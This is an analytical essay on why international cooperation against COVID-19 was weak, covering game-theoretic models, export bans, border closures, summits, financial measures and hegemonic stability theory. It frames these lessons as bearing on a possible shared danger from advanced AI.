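# Why global cooperation against COVID-19 was weak, and what that implies for a shared AI threat

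## What needs explaining, and what are the rival explanations?

COVID-19 killed about 7.1 million people by the official count, and estimates of the real toll run from 18 to 35 million. Every government had a reason to want the others to control the virus, but many scholars of international relations judged that states did little for each other. They disagree about why. International cooperation here means that states adjust their policies to one another's needs and give something up to do so. A hundred governments that close their schools in the same month are not cooperating in this sense if each acts only out of fear for its own hospitals.

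The disagreement matters for AI because rival states may come to share a danger from advanced AI, such as loss of control over a system or its misuse for mass harm. The lesson for AI depends on whether cooperation failed in 2020 because of who happened to hold office or because of rivalry between great powers.

### What public health advice asked of states

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, alerted the world to an unexplained pneumonia in China on 5 January 2020. On 30 January it declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alarm at the time. China had by then confirmed 7,711 cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them. On 11 March the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Mass vaccination started in December 2020. The emergency lasted until 5 May 2023. By then, according to the WHO (2023), health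 workers had given 13.3 billion doses of vaccine.

Over the first two of those years, public health officials wanted four things from governments: early reporting of outbreaks, open trade in medical goods, money for common tools, and vaccine sharing once vaccines existed. Most of this was already in the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), which accompanied the January declaration. It reminded governments that the International Health Regulations, the binding WHO rules on outbreaks, obliged them to share information. Its expert committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. Governments that held up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours had to send the WHO their reasons within 48 hours. The statement also called for help to poorer countries, including access to vaccines, which did not yet exist.

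Requests for money followed. According to the political scientist Joshua Busby's *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19* (2020), an appeal in early February sought $675 million for the WHO's own emergency work, and a scheme launched on 24 April to speed up tests, treatments and vaccines sought an initial $8 billion. In 2021, sharing came to include vaccine doses as well as money, partly through COVAX, a pooled scheme for buying vaccines.

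Each of these requests disadvantaged the state that complied, while much of the benefit went to others. A government that reported an outbreak promptly could expect its neighbours to turn away its travellers, and one that allowed mask exports might run short of masks.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that one state can enjoy without reducing it for others, and that no state can be prevented from enjoying. The genetic sequence of the virus is a clear example. China shared it in January 2020, laboratories elsewhere used it to build tests, and any laboratory's use of the sequence did not limit its use by others.

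A mask is not a public good, because two people cannot wear it at once. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to reduce biological risks, also excludes scarce antibiotics and protective equipment from public goods. A vaccine dose is harder to classify because only one person can receive it, but vaccination in one country may prevent variants that would cause disease in another. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* treats this effect as an externality, meaning a side effect on people who had no part in the decision.

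Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. A state can solve this by taxing its people. The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that no world government can tax states, so supplying public goods internationally depends on states' consent. The WHO's February appeal looks like a case of free riding. By one account that Busby cites, it had raised $1.2 million by early March, and it stood at $377 million on 20 April. But slow payment is weak evidence of motive, because some of the governments that paid late may have been overwhelmed.

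### Four kinds of situation

Whether free riding ruins a common effort depends on what each state would most like to happen. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, sorted situations by how a state ranks four outcomes: both sides cooperate, both refuse, it alone refuses, or it alone cooperates. (Anarchy here means only that no authority stands above states.)

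The best-known ranking is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two countries, A and B, might each make some of the equipment that the other's hospitals need, and each must decide whether to ban exports. Each pair of numbers shows A's ranking of an outcome, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B keeps exports open | B bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps exports open | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A bans exports | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

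A does better with a ban whether B keeps exports open (4 rather than 3) or bans them (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both impose bans and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept exports open. Promises do not help much, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

Oye describes conditions that weaken this result. Players who expect to meet again can respond in kind to cooperation or cheating, provided they can tell which occurred. Cooperation is also easier among fewer players. A pandemic meets neither condition well, because it strikes rarely and involves nearly 200 states, though those states deal with each other constantly on other matters.

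Swapping the 3s and the 4s in the table makes open trade on both sides the best outcome for each country. A country that bans exports while its partner stays open gets only its second-best outcome, so neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. This is the assurance game, which Oye calls the stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Cooperation can still fail, because a country that expects the other to impose a ban will impose one first.

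The same task can be either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, as Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods shows for disease eradication. Suppose that every country but one has cleared a disease. If the last country clears it too, the disease is gone everywhere and that country can stop vaccinating. If this saving exceeds the cost of the final push, the country will finish the job, and eradication is an assurance game. Otherwise, it prefers to leave the disease in place even though the world would be better off without it, and eradication is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (2003) had already concluded from a formal model that coordination will not always be enough, even when the global benefits of eradication exceed the costs.

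In the two remaining situations, cooperation in the strict sense does not arise. Under harmony, a state prefers to do its part whatever the others do. For example, a government that wants laboratories worldwide to start work on a virus immediately will publish its sequences without an agreement. Under deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual refusal to mutual cooperation. A president who gains more at home from a quarrel with a rival than from a joint plan is in deadlock with that rival, however much both populations would gain from the plan. Better treaties and information cannot resolve a deadlock, because no bargain exists that both sides want.

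Oye borrows a maxim from medical teaching that someone who hears hoofbeats should think of a horse before a zebra. Likewise, when states fail to cooperate, an observer should first suspect that one of them did not want to, and only then look for a shared interest that they failed to act on.

### How separate efforts add up

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules, and Barrett (2007) based much of *Why cooperate?* on them. Here, *q* is what each state contributes and *Q* is the amount of the good that everybody then enjoys.

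With total effort, *Q* is the sum of all the *q*s. Cutting transmission works roughly like this, since every infection a country prevents gives the virus fewer chances to travel or mutate. States will usually do some of this for their own sake, but less than would be best for all, because each counts only its own share of the benefit.

In a weakest-link problem, *Q* equals the smallest *q*. Eradication is the standard example, because a disease is not eradicated until every country has eliminated it.

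When a good depends on the best single effort, *Q* is the largest *q*. Inventing a vaccine is an example. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world uses. Under Barrett's condition, the country that gains most from such a good has reason enough to pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. Tropical diseases don't meet this condition, because the countries that would gain most cannot afford the research. COVID-19 easily met it, because it struck the countries with the largest research budgets. The condition applies to the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, but not to the doses themselves.

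These rules affect how much free riding to expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free riding when the weakest effort determines everyone's benefit, because anyone who shirks reduces their own benefit, and the most when only the best single effort counts, because one contributor is enough. Their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed both predictions.

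Cooperation can fail even when the temptation to shirk is weak. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) treats the control of COVID-19 as a weakest-link game and reports experiments in which this happened. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 10, and a player who picks 1 earns 70 whatever the others do. The players' interests coincide completely, yet over repeated rounds the average choice fell below 2. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's more successful experiments, the players moved in turn, so a later player could see what an earlier one had done, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

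Caparrós and Finus explain the collapse by the fear of other people's mistakes. That fear can be strong even when each player is unlikely to fail. Suppose that in a group of eight, each of the other seven has a 10% chance of dropping to level 1. The chance that none does is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, so choosing 7 earns about 67 on average, which is less than the safe 70. With 193 other players, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that none fails is only 14%.

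Inequality between countries makes cooperation harder. Each country has a level of disease control beyond which more effort isn't worth it to that country, and under a weakest-link rule the world gets only the lowest of those levels. Other countries can raise it only by paying the country with the lowest level to do more, so Caparrós and Finus conclude that unequal countries need to transfer money as well as coordinate.

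COVID-19 was probably not as pure a weakest-link problem as they suggest. New Zealand, which Busby counts among the better performers, closed its border and kept the virus largely out for many months while it spread almost everywhere else. That would have been impossible if every country's protection depended only on the country with the weakest controls. Control of the virus seems to have depended on countries' total effort as well as, to a large extent, the weakest link, with the balance varying according to each country's ability to keep infection out.

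### The puzzle

Busby wrote in April 2020, when the world had about 3 million confirmed cases. He started from the premise that states had generally found it easier to cooperate on health than on other subjects. Stopping an infection brings large joint gains, and the damage from inaction should make states worry less about who gains more. He judged pandemic control to be at least an assurance game, if not a case of harmony. So states should have been working together, and he found it "somewhat puzzling" that they were not.

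Great powers with opposed political systems have cooperated against disease before, despite their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and even tried to outdo each other. The United States and China cooperated on the Ebola outbreak while Barack Obama was president.

The precedents are less encouraging than they first appear. In the figures Barrett uses, smallpox eradication cost about $100 million beyond ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of more than 400 to 1, yet the campaign nearly failed for lack of money and political luck. It also required little of rich countries, which had already eliminated the disease at home. Ebola began in places that account for little of world trade. COVID-19, by contrast, shut down the economies of the states whose help everyone needed and caused shortages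 in all of them at once. Perhaps, then, cooperation on health was easy mainly when it required little of powerful countries.

That leaves part of the puzzle unexplained, because some of what states withheld in 2020 was also cheap. The WHO's February appeal was for about a tenth of the 2019 budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### Five explanations

Scholars have proposed five main answers, all of which appear at least in outline in Busby's article.

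- No leading power would lead: on this view, which draws on hegemonic stability theory, public goods depend on a hegemon, a state strong enough to supply them largely by itself and to induce others to contribute, and in 2020 the United States declined the part and nobody else took it.
- Nationalist-populists, who set a pure people against a corrupt elite and draw the boundary of that people at the nation's border, governed key states and saw little value in helping foreigners.
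- The United States and China cared about relative gains, meaning what each got from a deal compared with the other, and so passed up deals that would have helped both.
- Leaders practised blame avoidance, turning anger over deaths and lost jobs towards foreigners and international bodies with whom they would otherwise have had to work.
- Global health institutions were too weak and too scattered, since the WHO could not compel states and shared its field with many other bodies in a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no agreed order of rank.

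These explanations imply different games. Weak institutions are a natural explanation in an assurance game, where states would have cooperated if someone had been able to reassure them that others would too. The lack of a hegemon matters most where states are tempted to free ride. The other three explanations are closer to deadlock, because they imply that some of the people in charge did not want the common effort or wanted something else more.

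All five conditions held at once in the spring of 2020, so separating the explanations requires other cases, in which only some of the conditions hold. Busby put most weight on Donald Trump himself, who was then the US president, but granted that no single level of analysis explains everything.

Comparing countries can help test the populism explanation. If governments without populists kept masks and vaccines for themselves just as readily, populism was not necessary for that part of the failure. Comparing issues can help test the explanations based on relative gains and weak institutions. Concern about relative gains should have done the most harm where a deal could strengthen a rival, as with vaccine technology, and the least where it could not. A weak WHO should matter more for outbreak reporting, which runs through the agency, than for a trade in ventilators that two governments can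 arrange directly.

Comparison over time is the most tempting of the three. The WHO could not coerce states during the smallpox campaign either, so its lack of that power cannot alone explain why cooperation was weaker in 2020. In January 2021 the US presidency changed hands while China's rise continued and the WHO's rules stayed the same. Busby similarly compares the $1 billion that the Obama administration announced after the WHO declared an Ebola emergency with the $30 million that the Trump administration had given to the coronavirus appeal. American power had not collapsed in those six years, so the gap counts against a purely structural explanation. But the two sums are not directly comparable, because the first was a national spending plan and the second a contribution to a single fund. The United States also had only a handful of Ebola patients of its own in 2014.

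## Was cooperation against COVID-19 really weak?

Scholars who offer these explanations assume that states did little for one another. Whether they are right depends on what the response is compared with. The world certainly needed more cooperation than it got. Ruelens and Wouters (2021) find no coordinated response at first in *COVID-19 and the Trials and Tribulations of Global Health Governance*, and recall that on 11 March 2020 the head of the WHO complained of "alarming levels of inaction". But need is a harsh standard that hardly any joint effort against a pandemic would meet. Earlier crises make a fairer comparison, though few of them hit every government at once.

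The standard that best fits the meaning of cooperation is what each government would have done if it had thought only of its own people. Nobody can observe that directly, but a government that gives up masks, money or secrecy mainly to benefit foreigners is probably doing something it would not have done for its own people alone.

In *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the political scientist Jennifer Welsh (2022) ranks interaction between governments on a four-level scale. The lowest level is competition, in which governments protect their own people at others' expense. The second is diffusion, in which they copy what seems to work elsewhere. The third is coordination, in which they agree on a common rule or standard. The highest is cooperation, in which they make reciprocal commitments and align their policies. Western governments that watched how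 South Korea handled the virus were practising diffusion, which required no sacrifice. Welsh judges that most of the interaction in the first six months was diffusion.

### Export bans on medical supplies

Competition was clearest in the trade in medical supplies. By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly of goods such as masks, medicines and ventilators, according to the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Johnson (2020), in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*, cites this figure as evidence that governments put narrow or short-term interests first.

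The total counts each of the 27 European Union states separately, and falls to 54 if the EU is counted once. The choice matters because the EU's common export controls replaced bans that some member states had imposed on their own. The controls were a step towards cooperation within the EU, but they also restricted exports to countries outside it.

Welsh's claim that rich countries defied trade rules with these bans is probably too strong. WTO rules let members restrict exports temporarily to prevent or relieve critical shortages of essential products. On 30 March 2020, trade ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, accepted emergency measures provided they were "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary".

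Governments fell short most plainly on transparency. WTO members must report new restrictions as soon as possible, and within six months at the latest. By late April, 13 of the 46 members that had imposed restrictions had reported them (counting the EU as one member). Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues (2022), in *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis*, found 645 pandemic measures on food and medical goods by 9 October 2020, when the WTO's list of verified measures had 243. Reporting a ban takes a government very little effort, so ease was evidently not enough to secure cooperation.

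Governments had only partly reversed their curbs on medical exports by autumn 2020. Evenett and colleagues tracked these curbs by searching official websites and news in many languages each week, and a second analyst checked each find. The number of curbs rose from 6 in mid-February 2020 to 126 in mid-May, and 107 were still in force in mid-October. The affected share of world medical trade fell faster, from 7.4% at the end of April to 4.3% at the end of September, which suggests that governments lifted or narrowed some of the most sweeping curbs early. France and Germany removed theirs quickly, while Belgium and Italy kept theirs much longer.

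The rest of the reversal took years. By mid-October 2021 the G20 economies had phased out 54% of their pandemic export restrictions, according to WTO figures in Freight News' *Restraint evident in Covid-related trade-restrictive measures*. Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO report shows G20 trade restrictions increasing amidst economic challenges* reports that a year later the share was 77%, but the 17 remaining restrictions still covered $122 billion of trade. By mid-May 2023 the share was 83%, according to the WTO's *Report on G20 Trade Measures* (2023). Lifting a ban on mask exports does little for foreigners once masks are plentiful, so the later removals are poor evidence of cooperation.

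In mid-September 2020, 183 measures eased medical imports and 114 restricted exports, but most of the easing looks like part of national efforts to secure supplies rather than cooperation. Cutting the tariff on masks during a shortage mainly helps a country attract masks that would otherwise go elsewhere. Evenett and colleagues found that, across 108 governments, those with 10% more export restrictions tended to have about 5% more measures to ease imports. Australia, Chile and New Zealand have a better claim to restraint, because they eased medical imports without restricting exports.

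The bans covered only 7.4% of medical trade, but they were concentrated on goods that hospitals badly needed. Countries that at some point banned exports of protective equipment accounted for about 40% of world exports of it. Evenett and colleagues estimated the effect on prices by dividing the lost share of supply by the elasticity of import demand, which measures how much buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. If the elasticity is 2, for example, losing 40% of supply raises the price by 20%. Using this method, they estimated that the bans raised prices by 3.3% for medical products overall, 17.7% for protective equipment and 22.2% for face masks.

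These figures are calculations, not observed prices. They don't account for how long each ban lasted, which probably makes them too high, or for quotas and licences, which makes them too low. They are also based on trade in 2019, before demand soared. Still, the difference between masks and medical goods in general is large enough that even considerable errors would not eliminate it.

### Closed borders

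Johnson also reports that about 160 countries banned foreign travellers against the WHO's advice. That number comes from a February 2020 news article, published before most governments had closed their borders, but a later count is similar. The United Nations tourism agency surveyed 217 destinations, including some territories that are not states, and found that 156 were completely closed to international tourists on 27 April 2020 and all the others had some restriction (UNWTO, *World Tourism Remains At a Standstill as 100% of Countries Impose Restrictions*, 2020). Three weeks later, the share of closed destinations had risen from 72% to 75%, although seven destinations had begun to ease their rules (UNWTO 2020).

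Governments closed their borders on their own schedules. *COVID Border Accountability Project, a hand-coded global database of border closures* (Shiraef, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) lists North Korea as the first to do so, on 22 January. New closures peaked at 299, just after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. On 28 February, the WHO was still recommending against any restriction on travel or trade.

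Border closures were not necessarily failures of cooperation. The WHO's *Key considerations for repatriation and quarantine of travellers* (2020) acknowledged in February that restrictions may have a public health rationale early in an outbreak, while containment is still possible. New Zealand's experience suggests that the WHO's general recommendation against restrictions was bad advice for some countries. A government that shuts out a dangerous virus may also protect the countries to which its residents would have carried it.

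The stronger complaint is that governments could have agreed on when to close their borders, whom to exempt and how to keep goods moving, but didn't. Much of the world's air cargo flies in the holds of passenger planes, so cancelled flights delayed medical supplies just when hospitals needed them. Travel bans therefore harmed countries that had no say in them. They also gave governments less reason to report outbreaks early.

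### Summits without agreement

Meetings of leaders and ministers produced little to offset this. On 25 March 2020 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, failed to issue a joint statement. Welsh reports that its members could not agree on a name for the disease, because American officials insisted on "Wuhan virus". In a statement soon afterwards, G20 leaders promised to share research material, support the WHO and deal with shortages of medical supplies, but did not call for an end to the export bans several of them had imposed.

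They also promised to put $5 trillion into the world economy between them. This is by far the largest figure in the case for cooperation, but it is weak evidence because governments would probably have spent most of the money without a summit. With shops and factories shut, they had every reason to spend heavily at home, whatever other countries did. Some of the benefit reached trading partners, and the joint announcement may have steadied markets.

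Welsh describes how cooperation also broke down in the WTO, the WHO and the United Nations Security Council, where quarrels between the United States and China delayed a resolution for months. In May 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, the G20 held a special health summit in Rome that produced sixteen voluntary principles but no targets or dates. Welsh sees the G7 summit in June as the first real departure from countries putting themselves first. G7 members pledged 870 million vaccine doses over the following year, about 8% of the 11 billion the world was thought to need.

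Blame also hindered cooperation, particularly in the reporting of outbreaks. Johnson notes that some governments were slow to give the WHO crucial information because they did not want to reveal their weaknesses. By May 2020, more than 100 countries had backed a European call for an independent investigation of how the WHO had handled the disease. Their support reflects dissatisfaction with the WHO but is not evidence of late reporting, and a joint inquiry can itself be a form of cooperation. The United States went much further and announced that it would stop funding the agency.

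The record of the summits looks poor compared with earlier crises. The G20 led the response to the financial crisis of 2008, and an article in IPS Journal contrasts its performance in 2020 with its joint reaction to Ebola in 2014. The financial crisis is the better comparison because, unlike Ebola, it hurt the G20 countries. Johnson finds the poor record less surprising, arguing that governments are always tempted to blame international bodies, favour short-term interests and quarrel with experts, and that they resist only when someone leads them firmly. If so, the earlier successes need explaining at least as much as the failure of 2020.

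### Research and money

Scientists cooperated considerably better. A laboratory in Shanghai put the virus's genetic sequence online on 11 January 2020, before the Chinese government's own release. From March, the WHO's Solidarity trial tested existing drugs on hospital patients, eventually in 35 countries. Countries shared the work of recruiting patients, and each could use the results. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* calls vaccine development "a truly global effort", helped by multinational funding bodies and discussions among regulators about what evidence to require.

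This success had limits. *COVID-19 and Quality of Life* cites work by Fry and colleagues which found that research collaborations had smaller teams and narrower membership. Smaller teams are easier to organise in a hurry, so this may reflect urgency more than nationalism. Cooperation also weakened as research got closer to a product. While scientists were sharing data on the virus, the Trump administration was trying to secure exclusive access to a vaccine still in development.

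Financial officials also acted together. The US Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks through swap lines, and the G20 allowed poor countries to suspend payments on their debts. According to the IPS Journal article, China and India joined such a moratorium for the first time, although neither belongs to the Paris Club, the established group of creditor governments. This was a real advance on earlier crises, but it was modest relative to need, since the borrowers would still have to pay the money later.

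The largest financial measure was the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) issue of about $650 billion in special drawing rights in August 2021. Members can exchange these reserves for dollars or other hard currency. The IMF distributes them in proportion to members' shares in the Fund, so most went to countries that did not need them. The issue cost richer members little, because no parliament had to fund it from its budget. Even so, the United States had opposed an issue in 2020, which the IPS Journal article attributes to fear that Iran and China would benefit.

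### How international organisations responded

A few prominent quarrels might give a misleading picture of what international bodies did. In *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, Debre and Dijkstra (2021) examined 75 of these bodies, from the EU to the International Whaling Commission. They scored each organisation from 0 to 5 on its activity between March and June 2020, as described on its website. Organisations that did nothing scored 0, those that only issued statements scored 1, those that carried on with their existing tasks and tools scored 2 or 3, and those that took on new tasks or created new tools scored 4 or 5.

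On this scale, 22 organisations barely responded, 35 used what they already had and 18 expanded. The EU scored 5 for measures that included a €750 billion recovery fund financed by joint debt. The IMF scored 4 for new emergency lending. The WTO scored 2 for some trade statistics and a joint statement. The Universal Postal Union is typical of the middle group. In May 2020, only half of international post was reaching its destination because so many passenger flights had stopped. The union responded mostly with analysis, advice and small projects.

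Debre and Dijkstra then used a regression for ranked outcomes to find what distinguished the more active organisations. The size of the permanent staff was one of the best predictors. An organisation with ten times the staff of another was about 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. Organisations with broad mandates expanded more than specialised ones. Organisations that dealt with health, trade or borders did not expand significantly more than the rest, which is easier to explain if the response depended on having staff available than if it was driven by need.

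Having both the United States and China as members also made no significant difference to how boldly an organisation responded. This is only weak evidence against the view that their rivalry blocked cooperation. The estimate in the full model, which covers 73 organisations, is so imprecise that joint membership could have cut the odds of a bolder response by about three-quarters or multiplied them by five. Debre and Dijkstra call the measure crude. They add that many governing bodies did not meet in those months, so the two powers may have had no chance to block anything.

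A larger problem is that the scores measure activity, and Debre and Dijkstra say they did not assess whether any of it worked. An organisation with more staff may also keep a fuller website, which would raise its score even if it did no more than others. And a secretariat can be busy while its members refuse to help one another. The WHO is classed as having expanded because it began managing global supply chains with the World Food Programme, but that same spring governments were banning exports and the WHO's largest funder was threatening to leave.

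In *Immune to COVID*, written for a wider audience, Debre and Dijkstra drew the bolder conclusion that the pandemic had "reinvigorated" multilateralism. Their data support only the narrower claim that most international organisations kept operating and about a quarter took on new work. This rules out a general collapse, but it doesn't show how much governments were willing to give up for each other.

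### A scorecard by task

The grades below are judgements about how far governments and their agencies went beyond what each would have done alone.

| Task | Cooperation | One figure |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Strong on knowledge, weaker near a product | The Solidarity drug trial ran in 35 countries |
| Finance | Fairly strong, partly delayed | The IMF issued about $650 billion in reserves in August 2021 |
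| Outbreak reporting | Mixed, and soured by blame | More than 100 countries sought an inquiry into the WHO's response, according to Johnson |
| Trade in supplies | Weak, with a slow reversal | 80 countries and territories had restricted exports by 23 April 2020, by the WTO's count |
| Travel | Very weak | 156 of 217 destinations were closed to tourists on 27 April 2020, by UNWTO's count |
| Vaccine sharing | Weak and late | The G7 pledged 870 million doses in June 2021 against a need of 11 billion, according to Welsh |

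Cooperation against COVID-19 was weak on some tasks but not on others. It was stronger among scientists and central banks, and weaker where governments were competing for scarce goods or trying to escape blame. The differences in the table are hard to explain if cooperation always fails, or if a common danger is enough to make states act sensibly.

How much countries had to give up explains much of the pattern. A laboratory gives up little by publishing a genetic sequence, and a central bank that lends dollars expects them back, so some of this success is close to harmony, where countries help each other just by pursuing their own interests. Exporting masks during a shortage is a real sacrifice that voters can see.

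The sacrifices that cooperation required do not explain every failure. A joint statement by the G7 would have required no sacrifice, but the members failed to agree on one because they quarreled over blame. Reporting export bans to the WTO took almost no effort, yet many governments did not do it. Travel restrictions fit the explanation poorly for a different reason, since no scarce good was at stake at the border. Governments feared infection and how voters would react if they let it in.

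Cooperation may also have depended on who made the decision. Researchers, central bankers and the staff of large organisations could often act without asking a president or a cabinet, while political leaders decided on export bans and border closures. The effect of who decides is hard to separate from the effect of how much sacrifice is required, because the tasks that governments leave to specialists also tend to require little sacrifice. The IMF's issue of new reserves offers some evidence, since it required little sacrifice but needed the consent of governments. It did not happen until 2021, after the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, had dropped its objection to a measure that would also benefit its rivals.

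## Did cooperation fail because no leading power would lead?

The delay in the IMF's new reserves shows how much can depend on one government. Hegemonic stability theory holds that most international public goods depend on a leading power, and in 2020 the obvious candidate for that role was the United States.

### Unable or unwilling

The theory goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger's history of the Great Depression, *The World in Depression* (1973). Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* quotes his list of three things a leading country had to do in a slump: keep its market open to goods that were hard to sell elsewhere, make long-term loans abroad while business was bad, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had stabilised the world economy before the First World War. By 1929 it was too weak to do so, and the United States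 was strong enough but did not see it as its job. When a big bank in Vienna collapsed in 1931, nobody contained the panic, and it spread to Berlin and then to London and New York.

Kindleberger concluded that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Inability and unwillingness have different remedies. If no state is able to lead, several must pool their resources or give real powers to an international body, which Kindleberger considered the most attractive future but perhaps the least likely. If a state is able to lead but unwilling, the obstacle is its politics.

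In March 2020, the political scientist Steve Saideman argued in Duck of Minerva's *COVID-19 Breathes Life into Hegemonic Stability Theory* that the United States was able but unwilling to lead. Unlike Britain between the wars, it still had plenty of capacity. The international health system had relied on American experts, troops and money in emergencies, including to some extent during the Ebola outbreak. But the Trump administration feared that alarm about a pandemic would hurt the stock market in an election year. It tested few people and wanted the case numbers low. Saideman added that the resulting lack of good information would have prevented the United States from leading even if the president had wanted to.

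### Can a group replace a hegemon?

Suppose a public good costs 50 and brings the world benefits worth 100. A state that receives 60 of that will supply the good alone, because it gains 10, and the other states get the remaining 40 for free. A state that receives only 40 will not, because it would lose 10. So if the largest state's share of the benefits shrinks, there may be no state willing to supply the good alone.

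In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that this conclusion assumes states cannot act together. If two states each receive 40 from the good and split its cost of 50, each pays 25 and gains 15. Neither can free ride, because the good disappears if either stops paying. A former hegemon whose benefits have fallen from 60 to 40 is better off than before, since it now gains 15 instead of the 10 it gained when it paid alone.

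Sharing the cost gets harder as the group grows. If a good costs 50 and is worth 30 to each of three states, any two can split the cost and gain 5 each, while the third pays nothing and gains 30. Each state would like to be the one that pays nothing, so they may argue over who pays and never provide the good.

Snidal also distinguished a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the example, a benevolent hegemon pays the whole 50 itself. A coercive one might make the other states pay 30 of it, which would raise its gain from 10 to 40 and cut theirs from 40 to 10. Both versions describe leadership, but smaller states have much less reason to welcome the coercive one.

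The political scientist Joanne Gowa replied that the critics overstated their case, because the assumptions they attacked capture real barriers to free trade between states. Her defence is reasonable for trade, where many governments have to restrain themselves at once. It is less convincing for the WHO's first coronavirus appeal, which was small enough for Germany, Japan, Britain and France to split among themselves. The lack of a hegemon cannot fully explain why the money came slowly. Perhaps each of these governments was too busy with its own outbreak to organise the others, which is one of the jobs a hegemon is supposed to do.

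Robert Keohane raised a different objection, that institutions can outlast the power that built them. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) accepted that large states have more reason than small ones to supply collective goods and to organise others. But he noted that researchers had recently questioned whether even nineteenth-century Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions are hard to create but easier to keep. They help members see who is complying and reach new agreements more easily, so members may want to keep them after the hegemon has declined.

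The events of 2020 only partly support Keohane's argument. The WHO and the WTO kept working without American leadership, but they could not make their members cooperate on the most contentious issues, such as travel and trade in medical supplies.

### The pandemic as a public bad

In *Is COVID-19 the End of US Hegemony?* (2020), the political scientist Carla Norrlöf applies these ideas to the pandemic and treats COVID-19 as a public bad, the opposite of a public good. A pure public bad harms everyone, and the harm to one country does not reduce the harm to another. Global warming comes close, because no country can keep it out at the border.

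A country can keep a virus out to some extent, as New Zealand did. Norrlöf therefore regards the pandemic as a partly excludable bad, which makes protection against it more like a club good, whose benefits a group can keep to its members. This gives a powerful state less reason to lead. A state has a strong motive to pay for a global effort if it can protect its people only by ending the pandemic everywhere, but if it expects to shut the virus out, it may concentrate on its own border. Norrlöf observes that the United States used the crisis to reinforce its existing opposition to free movement.

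But the United States could not shift the harm abroad. In an economic crisis, a leading power can sometimes pass part of its losses to others, for instance by letting its currency fall so that its exports become cheaper and foreign firms lose sales. It cannot do this with an infection. Turning travellers away may keep out new cases, but it does not stop the virus already spreading inside the country. Americans therefore suffered the damage to their health and economy, and Norrlöf argues that this weakened the foundations of American leadership abroad.

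Norrlöf found one exception, monetary policy, where the United States did lead. She considers this more important for its position as a hegemon than its failures in health.

### The Federal Reserve's dollar loans

Banks and companies worldwide borrow in dollars. When investors rushed to hold dollars in March 2020, many of these borrowers struggled to get enough to repay their debts. Only the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, can create dollars without limit, and it supplied them through swap lines.

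The Fed takes little risk in a swap. It gives dollars to a foreign central bank and receives the same value in that country's currency. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its country's commercial banks and bears the loss if one of them defaults. When the swap ends, the two central banks exchange the currencies back at the original rate, and the foreign one pays interest.

The Fed already had standing arrangements to lend dollars to the central banks of Canada, Britain, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland. On 19 March 2020 it added nine more. It offered up to $60 billion each to Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and up to $30 billion each to Denmark, Norway and New Zealand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. The loans peaked at $449 billion in late May. The Fed also opened a facility that let other foreign central banks borrow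 dollars against the US government bonds they held, as Choi (2022) describes in *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility*.

Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* shows that the Fed's swap loans to other central banks grew about as much over two months in 2020 as they had after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The total was no larger than in the previous financial crisis, when swap loans reached nearly $600 billion in December 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Central Bank to the World*. The Fed also lent much more than the IMF, and lent it faster.

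This was almost exactly the third of Kindleberger's jobs, supplying cash in a panic. The first job is to buy what other countries cannot sell in a slump. The equivalent in a shortage is to keep selling goods that other countries are short of, and the United States did not do this. In April 2020 it restricted exports of masks and medical gloves, as many other countries did with their own supplies.

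The contrast is strong evidence that the United States had not simply become too weak to lead. A country that could lend hundreds of billions of dollars abroad could surely have paid much more of the WHO's $675 million appeal. It might still have led less well in health than in finance, because creating dollars requires different abilities from running laboratories or persuading governments to report outbreaks.

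The swap lines are weaker evidence that the United States was willing to make sacrifices for others. They protected Americans as well as foreigners, because foreign banks short of dollars might otherwise have sold American bonds and cut their lending to American companies. The Fed resembles the state in the numerical example that receives 60 and pays because its own benefit makes paying worthwhile. The Fed could also choose its partners, and poor countries were not among the 14 with swap lines. It did not need a new vote in Congress or an order from the president.

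### Leaving the WHO twice

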